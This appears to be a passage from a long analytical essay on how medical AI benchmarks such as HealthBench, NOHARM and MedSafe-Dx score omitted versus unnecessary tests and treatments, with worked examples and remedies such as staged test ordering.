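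Such errors could hide unnecessary care even when the rubric addresses it. Suppose the office worker's plan earns 5 points if it "recommends imaging only when red flags are present". The long plan lists the red flags but recommends an MRI regardless of them. A careless grader could find both imaging and red flags in the text and award the points, although the plan fails the criterion.

### Marking irrelevance directly

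The idea of marking irrelevant content predates HealthBench. In Google's first study of Med-PaLM, an early medical language model, in 2022, doctors judged whether each answer left out something important and, separately, whether it contained something it should not. In the 2023 evaluation of Med-PaLM 2, raters judged which of two answers contained more inaccurate or irrelevant information. This item counts unnecessary additions against an answer, but it combines inaccuracy with irrelevance, so a needless blood test and an invented drug would count in the same way.

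*Performance Assessment Strategies for Language Model Applications in Healthcare* (Garcia, Sidulova and Badano, 2025) describes a related evaluation of Med-PaLM M, a 2023 model that could also read medical images. Clinicians compared its reports on 246 chest X-rays with those of radiologists and rated them for accuracy, relevance and usefulness. The study rated relevance separately, but a rating for a whole report does not identify which statements were irrelevant.

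Another model is the objective structured clinical examination, a practical examination for doctors in which the candidate sees a simulated patient while an examiner fills in a marking sheet. A sheet for management plans can have separate items for choosing appropriate investigations, avoiding inappropriate ones, choosing appropriate treatments and avoiding inappropriate ones. The examiner could then mark down any needless test, including one that nobody had anticipated. But unless the examiner can give partial credit, a candidate loses the same marks for one needless blood test as for ten needless scans.

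Some studies leave irrelevant content out of the score. In *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information*, Sametinger, Maas and colleagues (2026) asked Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini four questions about each of 20 cancer drugs, covering precautions, storage, side effects and interactions. They collected the answers in June 2024, so the models are old. They split each answer into statements and matched these with statements in the fact sheets that a German cancer centre uses with its patients.

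The 2024 chatbots were very accurate but incomplete by this measure. Copilot and Gemini both had a median accuracy of 100%, but the median answer covered 61.1% of the relevant fact-sheet statements for Copilot and 73.8% for Gemini. However, the researchers rated accuracy only for statements that matched something in the fact sheets. They labeled the rest "unmatched statements", which did not affect the score, and noted that some were clinically irrelevant.

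The study does not give the number of unmatched statements, but another of its results allows a rough estimate. Gemini's checking feature highlighted 2,147 passages in its answers from June 2024, and 977 of them (46%) matched nothing in the fact sheets. Nearly half of what the chatbot wrote in those answers may have had no effect on its score. Its precision could have been anywhere from about 54%, if every unmatched passage was irrelevant, to close to 100%, if all of them were useful, and its accuracy could have been 100% in either case.

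### One grade for the whole plan

*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) used a broader grade to compare AI systems and doctors in primary care. It tested Doctorina, a commercial system that questions patients and recommends tests and treatment, alongside eight Polish physicians and four general-purpose language models. Each consulted with simulated patients by text, using 150 invented cases. Physician reviewers then gave every plan one grade for its diagnostic tests and one for its treatment, from 1 (excellent) to 5 (very poor).

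Nkansah and colleagues converted the grades to a scale from 0 to 100. For tests, Claude Opus 5 averaged 90.3, Doctorina 89.4 and the physicians 66.9. For treatment, they averaged 86.6, 83.7 and 61.2, respectively. The reviewers graded the tests as poor or very poor in 20.7% of the physicians' cases, 5.3% of Doctorina's and 4.7% of Claude's.

These results could suggest that the AI systems chose tests better than the physicians did, but the grades do not show whether they ordered too many, and nobody counted the unnecessary items. The guideline for reviewers defined "poor" as important omissions, inappropriate investigations or treatment of questionable appropriateness, so a physician who forgot a necessary blood test and a model that added a needless CT scan could get the same grade.

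The scale also penalises too little testing more than too much. A plan for tests was "very poor" only if it critically under-investigated the patient, so by the guideline even a plan that ordered every available test would only be "poor". This could be a reasonable judgement about safety, but it favours systems that order more tests. The models in the NEJM AI study ordered more than doctors did, but the comparison cannot show whether Doctorina does too.

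Other features of the study favoured the AI systems. The physicians had about six hours for 30 typed consultations, or 12 minutes each including the written plan, so they may have left out items they would have ordered in a clinic. The reviewers could see who had written each plan, and six of the study's nine authors have ties to the company. These problems would matter less if the study had reported appropriate, missing and unnecessary items separately, because other researchers could then check which kind of error accounted for the difference.

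### Objections to penalties

Clinicians can list what a good plan should contain, but not everything it should leave out. The office worker, for example, does not need an MRI, a bone scan, a vitamin D test or a sleep study. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this difficulty is one reason rubrics contain so few negative criteria.

Guidelines can supply some of the missing criteria. *GAPS* (2025) describes a method that automatically derives both positive and negative criteria from published guidelines, so that they do not depend on what one physician thought of. This would work well for the office worker's MRI but less well for routine blood tests, where guidelines are vaguer. A rubric could cover those tests with a general criterion, such as deducting 2 points for every test whose result could not change the patient's treatment. Applying that criterion would take much more clinical judgement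 than checking whether a plan mentions an MRI.

Alternatively, researchers could collect all the items that the models recommend and ask a panel to rate each one without knowing where it came from. The panel would not have to predict what the models would recommend, although a new model might recommend items that the panel had not rated. Item ratings also allow more precise measures than a total score. For example, NOHARM's restraint measure is the proportion of appropriate items among the appropriate and uncertain items recommended.

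Penalizing everything outside the rubric would be simpler but would also penalize valid additions. If the office worker's short plan also recommended heat, which Earwood and colleagues support, a 3-point penalty for any unlisted item would lower its score from 78% to 61%. Such a rubric could also penalize the guideline-backed care that some AI plans added in the NEJM AI study. Even an official reference can be too narrow. The fact sheets in the cancer drug study mainly listed interactions with over-the-counter products, so a correct warning about a prescription drug might not match anything in them.

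The best approach is to treat unlisted items as unknown until a panel has judged them. Items the panel considers appropriate can earn points, inappropriate ones can lose points, and uncertain ones can count for nothing. Sametinger and colleagues did something similar but never judged the unmatched statements. Panel review costs more than automated grading, but reviewing a sample of answers would be enough to estimate how many unlisted items are unnecessary.

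Experts also disagree about relevance. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by physicians on whether answers met particular criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, even though HealthBench's developers had chosen criteria with broad agreement. The rate was 25.8% for criteria about emergency referrals and 30.0% for those about asking for missing information. If a penalty depends on one physician's opinion of a referral, a colleague would therefore often not have given it.

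This objection applies to positive criteria too, so it is not a good reason to drop negative ones. A better response is to ask several experts and make penalties large only where they agree. Better case descriptions may also help. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. Physicians might agree more about the office worker's MRI if the case stated her age, reflexes and previous scans. But missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so the improvement would probably be small.

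Restricting a benchmark to the least disputed criteria can also make it too easy. HealthBench Consensus uses only 34 criteria that physicians broadly agreed on, and every OpenAI model from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra has an adjusted score between 94% and 97% on it. These scores are now too close to distinguish the models, even though the same models score from 39.6% to 64.7% on HealthBench Professional.

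The most serious objection is that penalties may teach models to leave out care that patients need. Suppose a model earns *a* points for recommending something the patient needs, loses *b* points for recommending something she does not, and gets nothing for leaving it out. As with the treatment threshold, recommending the item then raises the expected score only if the probability that she needs it is above *b*/(*a* + *b*). With a reward of 4 and a penalty of 6, this cutoff is 60%. That might be sensible for an MRI, but it would be dangerous for an urgent referral that has a 40% chance of saving the patient's life.

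The formula also suggests a remedy, which is to give each item points in proportion to the benefit and harm at stake. If an urgent referral earns 10 points when the patient needs it and loses 3 when she does not, the threshold falls to 23%. *WHBench* similarly weights different kinds of failure, deducting 5 points for failing one of its safety criteria and 1 point for poor formatting. A benchmark could also include parallel cases in which the extra item is necessary, like those in the Annals study, so that a model that learned never to mention scans would lose points.

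Some evidence suggests that models can write less without losing useful content. On HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were 15% shorter than its predecessor GPT-5.5's, and its unadjusted score rose from 57.2% to 64.1%. But on the original HealthBench, its answers were 24% shorter and its unadjusted score fell from 58.4% to 55.6%. There it left out some content that the physicians had wanted, though the scores do not show whether patients would have been worse off without it.

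## Does holding back make advice less safe?

Holding back makes advice less safe when a model leaves out care that the patient needs, and current evidence suggests that models often do. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested 31 models, some from 2024, on real questions from doctors. About three-quarters of the severe errors were omissions, and the models whose plans contained the smallest share of doubtful items were not the safest. But the benchmark measures only harm to the patient's health, so a needless blood test hardly affects the scores. The benchmark's cases are also harder than those in an ordinary clinic.

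### One hundred questions to specialists

NOHARM stands for Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine. Its cases come from electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary-care doctor writes to a specialist about a patient and the specialist answers based on the medical record. The researchers began with 16,399 consultations and kept the 4,356 that were recent and had a specialist's answer. Three physicians sampled these and chose 149 cases that were clinically significant and detailed enough. They changed ages, test results and other details to protect the patients' privacy. Specialists then reviewed the cases, and a case was excluded if even one specialist rejected it. The final set has 10 cases from each of 10 specialties, including cardiology, dermatology and neurology.

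To list the things a doctor might do in each case, the researchers asked eight language models, including GPT-4o from 2024 and GPT-5 from 2025, for appropriate and inappropriate recommendations. The models gave 17,278. A physician merged the duplicates, which left 4,249 possible actions, or about 42 per case. Three physicians then rated each action without seeing one another's ratings, for a total of 12,747 ratings.

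The raters used the RAND/UCLA scale, with definitions of harm from the World Health Organization added. The severity of an error depends on how far the rating is from the middle of the scale:

| Error | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out an action rated | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Recommending an action rated | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Neither including nor omitting an uncertain action (rated 4 to 6) counts as an error. An error counts as severe only if all three raters considered it severe.

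The three ratings fell within two points of each other for 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions. That is good agreement, but the figure excludes the uncertain actions, which include many of the needless tests.

### Safety, Completeness and Restraint

The December 2025 version gave each model three scores. Safety measures how well its plans avoid harm, counting 1 for a mild error, 5 for a moderate one and 25 for a severe one. Completeness is the share of the highly appropriate actions that the model recommended:

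Completeness = highly appropriate actions recommended / all highly appropriate actions.

Restraint measures how well the model avoids uncertain actions:

Restraint = appropriate actions recommended / (appropriate + uncertain actions recommended).

For example, suppose a doctor asks about a 60-year-old man who is tired and has anaemia caused by a lack of iron. In a man of his age, the cause could be a bowel cancer that is slowly bleeding. An invented rubric for him has seven actions:

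- examine the stomach and bowel with a camera (rating 9)
- start iron tablets (8)
- repeat the blood count in a month (8)
- test the thyroid (5)
- measure vitamin B12 (5)
- scan the abdomen with ultrasound (5)
- give a blood transfusion (2)

Leaving out the camera examination adds 25 points of harm. Leaving out the iron or the repeat blood count adds 5, as does recommending the transfusion. The worst possible plan would therefore have 40 points. A simple way to express Safety as a percentage is

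Safety = 1 − (points of harm in the plan / largest possible number of points).

The table uses this formula and treats ratings of 8 and 9 as highly appropriate. Its figures illustrate how the scores behave and are not comparable with the benchmark's own figures.

| Plan | Harm | Safety | Completeness | Restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35 | 12.5% | 0% | undefined |
| Iron and repeat blood count | 25 | 37.5% | 67% | 100% |
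| The three appropriate actions | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The three appropriate and three uncertain actions | 0 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| All seven actions | 5 | 87.5% | 100% | 50% |

Wu and colleagues wrote an "Avoider" prompt that pushed models towards making very few recommendations and a "Maximizer" prompt that pushed them towards making very many. In this case, an extreme maximizer might recommend all seven actions. An extreme avoider might recommend only the iron and the blood count, a plan that has perfect Restraint but could miss a cancer.

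A plan with exactly the three appropriate actions gets full marks on every score, so restraint need not make advice less safe. The risk arises when a model cannot identify which actions the patient needs, because any doubtful action it leaves out could be essential.

The table also shows a gap in each score. Adding three uncertain tests does not lower Safety, and adding the transfusion does not lower Restraint, because the Restraint formula excludes inappropriate actions.

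### Severe errors were mostly omissions

In the December 2025 version of the paper by Wu and colleagues, which included some models from 2024, omissions made up 76.6% of the severe errors. Wu and colleagues also scored a hypothetical model that recommended nothing. It made at least one severe error in about 29% of cases, compared with 22.2% for the worst real model and about 9% for the best.

Recommending nothing was not the worst policy by every measure, however. According to PPC Land, a trade news site, it led to 29 severe errors in the 100 cases, while OpenAI's o4-mini, from 2025, made 39.9. A plan that leaves out everything contains every possible omission, so if the researchers counted both in the same way, o4-mini cannot have made more than 29 severe omissions. At least 11 of its severe errors must have been harmful recommendations. For a weak model, then, recommending the wrong thing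 can also be a serious danger. (PPC Land adds that every system made more than 29 severe errors, but its own figures contradict this. Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025, made 11.8.)

Recommending nothing is also much more extreme than leaving out unnecessary tests. The office worker's short plan omits the MRI and the blood panel but tells her which symptoms should prompt her to return, a warning the imaginary model would also omit.

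Ten internists answered a subset of the cases, using internet searches and medical references but no AI. On Safety, the best model scored 9.7 percentage points higher than the doctors, who scored 19.2 points higher than the weakest models, some of which were from 2024. The average model, including the older ones, scored 15.6 points higher than the doctors on Completeness. On Restraint, there was no statistically significant difference between doctors and models, old or new.

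This last result is compatible with the NEJM AI study, in which models ordered far more than doctors, because Restraint is a proportion, not a count. Suppose a doctor recommends six appropriate actions and four uncertain ones, while a model recommends nine appropriate and six uncertain. Both have a Restraint of 60%, but the model has recommended 50% more uncertain actions. Models can therefore match doctors on Restraint and still cost the health system more. Ten doctors are also too few to rule out a moderate difference in Restraint.

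### The inverted U

Wu and colleagues compared Safety and Restraint across 176 systems, including combinations of models that reviewed one another's plans. Safety was highest at intermediate levels of Restraint and lower at both ends.

The decline at the high end occurs because a system that makes only high-confidence recommendations will leave out some things that patients need. OpenAI's o3-mini, from January 2025, had the highest Restraint of any model, at 70.1%, but did poorly on Safety and Completeness. Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, showed a similar pattern.

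Uncertain actions do not count against Safety, so the decline at the low end needs a different explanation. A system that recommends many uncertain actions is most likely also bad at recognising harmful ones. If so, the extra tests themselves may cause little of the harm, and removing them would not make the system much safer.

The curve compares different systems, so it does not prove that making one model more restrained would make it less safe. The systems also differ in medical knowledge, how they follow instructions and how much they write. Most of the 176 systems were combinations of the same few dozen models, so they provide less independent evidence than 176 separate models would.

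Models could also become both more restrained and more complete. Even o3-mini, the most restrained model in the 2025 test, recommended about three uncertain actions for every seven appropriate ones. The most complete model recommended only 67.1% of the highly appropriate actions. These models were leaving out needed care while recommending doubtful care, so a general instruction to do more or less would correct one fault but worsen the other. Larger models and those that reason before answering tended to have higher Restraint, but size and reasoning did not reliably predict Safety or Completeness.

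### The 2026 version

In mid-2026, Wu and colleagues published a thoroughly revised version. It keeps the 100 cases and adds 1,000 variants with changes that should not affect the right plan, such as an extra item in the medical history. It covers 45 language models and four clinical systems that search medical sources before answering, but the main analysis uses only 20 recent models and the four clinical systems. According to the *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard*, the ARISE research network's public repository, each system now writes its plan as free text, which other language models compare with the specialists' ratings.

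The main findings about omissions held up in the new version, where omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors. Individual systems made a severe error in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for a plan that recommends nothing. In the December 2025 version, the figure for recommending nothing was about 29%. That plan is the same in both versions, so the increase must come from changes to the benchmark. Comparisons between the two versions are therefore unreliable, even for the same model.

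The new main score combines precision P and recall R, with each action weighted by severity:

F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

Mild errors now have a weight of 1, moderate errors 8, severe errors 24 and uncertain actions one-third each. For the man with anaemia, the plan with only iron and a repeat blood count would have an F1 of 57.1%. A plan with all three appropriate actions plus the thyroid test, the B12 test and the ultrasound would have an F1 of 98.8%. Adding the three uncertain tests would therefore lower F1 by 1.2 percentage points, and leaving out the camera examination would lower it by 42.9.

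The revised study also varied the prompts given to the same models, which tests cause and effect better than comparing different models. Two prompts encouraged complete recommendations, one in about 200 words and the other in about 500. General-purpose models scored higher with these prompts than without them, but the four clinical systems scored lower.

This suggests that general-purpose models do leave out useful advice unless asked for it. The clinical systems may already have been close to the best balance, which would fit the inverted U. But their developers presumably tuned them to answer in a particular way, and any new instruction, including a word limit, could have disrupted that. A higher F1 also does not mean that all the additional recommendations were needed, since uncertain ones lower the score so little.

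### Doctors who left out the model's suggestions

The new version includes a randomised study of 101 American generalist physicians. Each wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, a model from 2026, and two with any resources they liked. The physicians scored higher with access to AI, but still lower than leading models working alone. They often left out appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested. Combining all its recommendations with the physicians' own would have produced plans that scored higher than either alone.

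The physicians in this study were too selective about GPT-5.4's advice, whereas the health workers in Nigeria had accepted too many poor suggestions about tests from GPT-4. GPT-5.4 is newer, and its advice was probably better. The cases also called for specialist knowledge that a generalist might lack. The scoring explains part of the contrast too. Accepting everything is a good strategy when missing an action can lose 24 points and including an uncertain one loses a third of a point. The physicians did not have to arrange the extra tests or deal with the results.

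Companies have since publicised their own results on the new version. AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) gives an F1 of 86.15% and a severe-error rate of 2.9% for LiSA, its clinical system. *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety* (Phull, 2026) reports that Doximity's system scored higher than the 2026 models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Medscape announced that its Clarus model had scored 88.6%, ahead of 86.2% for the best published rival, according to PMLiVE's *Medscape Reports Strong AI Benchmark Results, Details Proprietary ClinVal Framework*.

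These F1 scores are not directly comparable with the much lower ones in ICT&health's *12 most accurate AI models for medical questions*, published in March 2026. The 2025 version of LiSA led that list with 62.3%, but this was an overall score on the first version of the benchmark. The newer scores also combine omissions with unnecessary recommendations, so they do not show whether the latest systems recommend fewer needless tests.

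### Wasteful care and the uncertain category

NOHARM provides strong evidence that models leave out important care, but much weaker evidence about unnecessary care. The main reason is that Wu and colleagues told raters to consider medical harm to the patient and to ignore financial cost and the burden on the health system. They acknowledge that many wasteful actions fell into the uncertain category as a result.

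A thyroid test for the office worker would probably have had no effect on a model's Safety score. Drawing the blood is almost harmless, so a rater thinking only of her health might give the test a 4 or a 5. A plan with ten such tests would then be rated as safe as a plan with none. A cautious rater might consider the false alarms and give the test a 3, but that would still count as only a mild error.

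Safety scores also favour including tests when a model is unsure. If omitting a needed test is a severe error and recommending a needless one is a mild error, the treatment-threshold formula with weights of 25 and 1 favours the test whenever the patient's probability of needing it exceeds 1/26, or 3.8%. If the needless test counts as uncertain, the formula favours it at any probability above zero. Weighting a missed cancer 25 times as heavily as a sore arm is not excessive, but a model that followed this policy would order a great many tests.

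The finding that 76.6% of severe errors were omissions is compatible with widespread overuse, because it covers only severe errors and unnecessary care is seldom a severe error. If 100 plans contained 20 severe omissions, 5 severely harmful recommendations and 400 needless blood tests, omissions would make up 80% of the severe errors, even though needless tests outnumbered severe omissions by 20 to 1.

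Eight language models suggested the possible actions, so the lists probably cover the extra tests that models tend to recommend. But the new version calculates precision only from recommendations that match something on a list, so an unlisted needless test would not lower precision. Essential care that none of the eight models suggested could also be missing from the lists, and leaving it out would then not count as an omission.

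Automated grading may exaggerate omissions in short plans. If a plan for the man with anaemia says to "look for a source of bleeding", a doctor would understand that he needs a camera examination, but the grader might mark the examination as missing. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this problem, though their grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. They also tried lowering the recall scores of unusually long answers. This hardly changed the ranking of the models, so length alone is unlikely to explain why the highest-ranked models did best.

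Finally, the raters' standards reflect practice at academic medical centres, where doctors see complicated patients and have every test available. A panel of rural family doctors might have rated some tests lower.

### Why routine visits may differ

In every NOHARM case, a doctor was unsure enough to ask a specialist. The researchers then favoured clinically significant cases, so probably few of the patients needed only reassurance. Wu and colleagues describe the cases as slightly perplexing and caution that the findings may not apply to straightforward primary care.

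Whether a longer plan is safer can depend on how often a short plan would miss something serious. Suppose the longer plan adds two needless items per patient, each a mild error, and catches half of the severe omissions that the short plan would make. With the December 2025 weights, the needless items add 200 points of harm for every 100 patients. If the short plan would miss something serious in 20 of those patients, the longer plan catches 10 of the omissions and prevents 250 points of harm, so it is safer. If the short plan would miss something serious in only one patient in 100, as might be true of ordinary back pain, the longer plan prevents an average of 12.5 points and still adds 200. The two plans are equally safe when the short one would miss something serious in 16% of patients.

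The same problem affects a newer benchmark that has a published penalty for each error. Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard* tests whether a model flags synthetic patients who need prompt attention and no others. A model loses 7 points for missing a serious case and 1 for escalating a benign one. Of the 900 patients, 640 are serious and 260 are benign. In *MedSafe-Dx v0.3*, Claude Opus 5.5, from 2026, had the highest score of 20 models, at 73.5. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, had the lowest, at −116.6, which is lower than it would have scored by escalating every patient.

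The benchmark has so many serious cases that escalating every patient is a fairly good policy. The table compares it with a hypothetical clinic where 5% of patients have serious conditions, using the same prices.

| Patients | Cost of escalating everybody | Cost of escalating nobody |
|---|---|---|
| MedSafe-Dx (640 serious, 260 benign) | 260 | 4,480 |
| Hypothetical clinic (45 serious, 855 benign) | 855 | 315 |

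Neither policy would be acceptable in a real clinic, where a model should be able to find most of the 45 patients with serious conditions. But tuning a model on the benchmark's patients would make it escalate whenever a case was uncertain, and in the clinic most of the patients in those uncertain cases would be well.

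## What reduces unnecessary recommendations?

The largest measured saving came from a Microsoft system that orders tests in rounds and tracks their cost. It spent about 70% less than the same language model alone and diagnosed just as many patients correctly. But every patient in that experiment had a hard-to-diagnose disease, so the saving may not extend to people like the office worker, who need no tests. Other remedies had smaller effects, or helped models choose better tests without reducing the number of unnecessary ones.

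### Instructions to spend less

The NEJM AI study tested two kinds of instruction. One asked the models to be cost-conscious, and the other, according to TechTarget, asked them to be extremely unwilling to spend money. The plans became cheaper, but neither instruction brought their cost down to that of the doctors' plans, which would have taken a 69% cut.

If models added tests only because an extra line in a plan carries no penalty, the extreme version of the instruction should have removed nearly all of the extra tests, but it did not. Some of the excess therefore probably comes from misjudging what patients need, which an instruction about money does not correct.

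A lower price also doesn't show that a model dropped the right items. Suppose the MRI in the office worker's long plan costs $240 and the five blood tests cost $40 together. Dropping the MRI saves 86% of that $280 but leaves five needless tests, so precision rises only from 33% to 38%. Dropping the blood tests saves 14% and raises precision to 75%. The first change would therefore look better in a study that measures dollars, and the second in one that counts items.

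For other patients, the most expensive item is essential. The 60-year-old man with anaemia needs a camera examination of his bowel, which costs far more than iron tablets or a blood count. A model that favours cheaper plans might omit it, and the average price would fall just as it would if the model omitted a pointless scan. Researchers would need paired cases like those in the Annals study to tell these omissions apart. Aran told Stanford Health Policy that the next advance should be systems that "know what is enough", which is harder than spending less.

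### Ordering tests in rounds

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), by Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft, describes the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator, a program that coordinates several uses of a language model. The researchers tested it on a benchmark made from 304 difficult cases in the New England Journal of Medicine.

Each case begins with a short summary of the patient. The doctor or AI system can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. Another language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case and reveals a finding only when specifically asked for it. Every test has a price, and every visit to a doctor adds $300.

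The orchestrator has one language model play a panel of five doctors, who work through each round in turn:

1. The first lists the three most likely diagnoses with their probabilities, and updates them after each new finding.
2. The second picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between those diagnoses.
3. The third argues against the leading diagnosis and looks for a test that could disprove it.
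4. The fourth proposes cheaper tests that would give the same information, and rejects expensive ones that are unlikely to help.
5. The fifth checks that the orders are valid and the reasoning is consistent.

The panel then asks a question, orders tests or gives its diagnosis. In the version with a budget, the system also estimates what the tests will cost and can cancel them. Once the results arrive, the next round begins.

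| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 20% | $2,963 |
| OpenAI's o3 alone | 79% | $7,850 |
| Orchestrator using o3, with a budget | 80% | $2,396 |
| Orchestrator using o3, set for highest accuracy | 86% | $7,184 |

On its own, o3 spent 2.6 times as much as the doctors, close to the threefold gap in the NEJM AI study. With the orchestrator and a budget, it spent 19% less than the doctors. The model's tendency to order too much can therefore be changed, at least on cases like these.

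Working in rounds probably explains part of the saving. Suppose a $20 blood test settles the diagnosis in 70% of patients, and the rest need a $500 scan. A plan written all at once has to include both, at $520 per patient. Waiting for the blood result before ordering the scan lowers the average to $170 (20 + 0.3 × 500) and leads to the same diagnoses. But the orchestrator differs from o3 alone in several ways, including the five roles and the budget, so the comparison doesn't show how much each difference contributed.

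The comparison with doctors is less persuasive. The doctors worked without colleagues, reference books or internet searches, on cases that the journal had published because they were difficult. In practice, a general doctor would have sent many of these patients to a specialist.

The more important limitation for studying unnecessary care is that Microsoft's benchmark includes no patients who are healthy or have a minor complaint. An orchestrator that always ordered at least one cheap round of tests could score very well on it and still test every patient for whom the doctors in the NEJM AI study ordered nothing. The benchmark also ends with the diagnosis, so it cannot detect needless drugs or referrals.

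Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) cites the orchestrator to support the claim that AI is better than doctors at choosing tests with cost in mind. That is a fair reading of the orchestrator's results on difficult cases. Two months later, the NEJM AI study found the opposite in ordinary visits, though the systems it tested had to write the whole plan at once.

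### Looking up the right scan

Another remedy is to take the final decision away from the model. The American College of Radiology's criteria already state which scan, if any, suits each kind of patient. However, *Evidence Is All You Need* (Yao, Chae et al., 2024) cites a study in which fewer than 1% of physicians turned to these criteria first when ordering a scan.

In their method, a language model reads a one-sentence summary of the patient and picks the closest of 224 topics in the criteria. An ordinary program then looks up the recommended scan, if any, for that topic. For the office worker, the model would only have to recognise low back pain, and it could not add an MRI "just in case".

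Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, chose scans at least 40% more accurately with the lookup than when it recommended them directly. It also recommended fewer unnecessary scans and missed fewer necessary ones. All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are historical.

Part of that advantage came from the test's design. The researchers determined the correct scan for each patient from the patient's topic, using the same table as the lookup. A model that picked the right topic therefore got the right scan automatically, while a model that recommended a scan directly could lose credit for a reasonable alternative.

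A second comparison avoided this problem. A radiologist and two medical students agreed on the best scans for 141 descriptions of emergency patients. The researchers compared those choices with the scans the patients' doctors had ordered and the scans two models from 2024 recommended. Each model could name up to three scans.

| | Doctors | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | Llama 3 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
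| Accuracy | 39.0% | 40.8% | 33.3% |
| Scans per patient | 1.40 | 1.74 | 2.00 |
| Unnecessary imaging | 5.5% | 6.9% | 8.1% |
| Missed imaging | 6.0% | 13.7% | 22.2% |

Both of these 2024 models ordered more scans than the doctors and also missed more patients who needed one, though for Claude the difference in missed scans could be due to chance. The older Claude model ordered 24% more scans per patient than the doctors but had nearly the same rate of unnecessary imaging, probably because this rate counts only patients who needed no scan and got one. It leaves out an unneeded second scan for someone who needed only the first.

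Yao and colleagues also tested whether the lookup helps people. Medical students and emergency residents ordered scans for 50 simulated patients, one a minute, and saw recommendations from the older 2024 Claude model for half of them. The recommendations helped participants choose better scans, raising accuracy by 8.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 14.0). The rate of unnecessary scans hardly changed (0.8 points higher, with an interval from 1.2 lower to 2.7 higher), and neither did the rate of missed scans.

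The lookup can be unsafe because it gives the same answer for every patient under a topic, even when the criteria recommend different care for different kinds of patient. For suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, the criteria recommend no scan for a patient at low risk whose blood test is negative, and a CT scan for a patient at high risk. The researchers kept only one typical kind of patient per topic, so the lookup can't make this distinction. If the typical patient with low back pain has no red flags, the lookup would correctly recommend no MRI for the office worker, but it would also recommend none for the patient with cauda equina syndrome unless the model put him under a different topic.

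A better version would have the model choose the kind of patient as well as the topic. That would bring back some of the judgement that the lookup was meant to avoid, but a doctor could check the model's choices more easily than a free-text plan. Yao and colleagues suggest extending the method to guidelines on endoscopy and alcohol withdrawal, though it would work less well for the vaguer guidelines on routine blood tests.

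### Ranking the items and cutting the list

A limit on the number of recommendations forces a model to leave some out. The preventive care study by Avnat and colleagues most clearly shows the benefits and drawbacks. The table compares its long visits with its short ones, which left five minutes for prevention. The medians also include the doctors' answers, and the last row is a rough product of the first two.

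| | First patient, long visit | First patient, short visit | Second patient, long visit | Second patient, short visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Services rated as likely | 11.5 | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| Life-years gained per service | 1.10 | 1.42 | 1.33 | 1.76 |
| Life-years gained in total | 12.7 | 5.7 | 12.0 | 7.0 |

The average gain per service rose by about 30% for each patient, so the shorter lists kept the more valuable services. If the models and doctors had dropped services at random, the average would have stayed about the same. But the total gain fell by 55% for the first patient and 41% for the second. The list contained only recommended services, so each omission lost some benefit unless the doctor returned to that service at a later visit.

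The same cut would do less damage to a list that contains unnecessary items, as long as the model ranks them last. No model or group of doctors reached the highest gain possible for the number of services it chose. GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, had the best results in short visits, with 1.67 life-years per service for the first patient and 2.43 for the second.

In a further experiment, the models revised the doctors' average ratings instead of starting from scratch. When the prompt stated the length of the visit, the revised lists for long visits gained 0.08 more life-years per service than the doctors' lists for the first patient and 0.24 more for the second. Revision helped when the list was long enough to contain weak choices. For short visits, where the doctors had already narrowed the list down, the revised lists were slightly worse than the doctors'. Telling the models how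 many services to choose worked no better than telling them how long the visit was.

These results are evidence against setting the same limit on the number of recommendations for every patient. The office worker's plan may need three items, while a plan for someone with diabetes, kidney disease and a new cough may need fifteen. A plan's length alone is also a poor guide to its safety. In the 2025 version of NOHARM, the models, some of them from 2024, averaged 5.1 to 14.4 recommended actions per case, and Wu and colleagues found no correlation between the number of actions and the number of harmful errors.

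### Training in simulated consultations

Training can change what a model recommends, even when the model is given no limit or special instruction. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) trained Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, to interview psychiatric patients. The model practised on simulated patients who revealed important facts only if it built rapport and asked the right questions. A second language model graded each interview against a clinical rubric, and the training favoured behaviour that received high grades.

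To test the trained model, 32 psychiatrists acted as patients in 60 scenarios. They played each of their scenarios twice, once with the trained model and once with the original. A separate panel of 15 psychiatrists rated the transcripts and plans without knowing which model had produced them.

| Share of consultations | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive and appropriate treatment | 26.7% | 46.7% |
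| Comprehensive and appropriate investigations | 28.3% | 50.0% |
| Some inappropriate treatment | 20.0% | 11.7% |
| Some inappropriate investigation | 16.7% | 16.7% |

The training clearly made the plans more complete. It may also have reduced inappropriate treatment, from 12 of the 60 consultations to 7, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.20). The share of consultations with an inappropriate investigation did not change, though with only 60 scenarios, the true change could be as large as around 13 percentage points in either direction.

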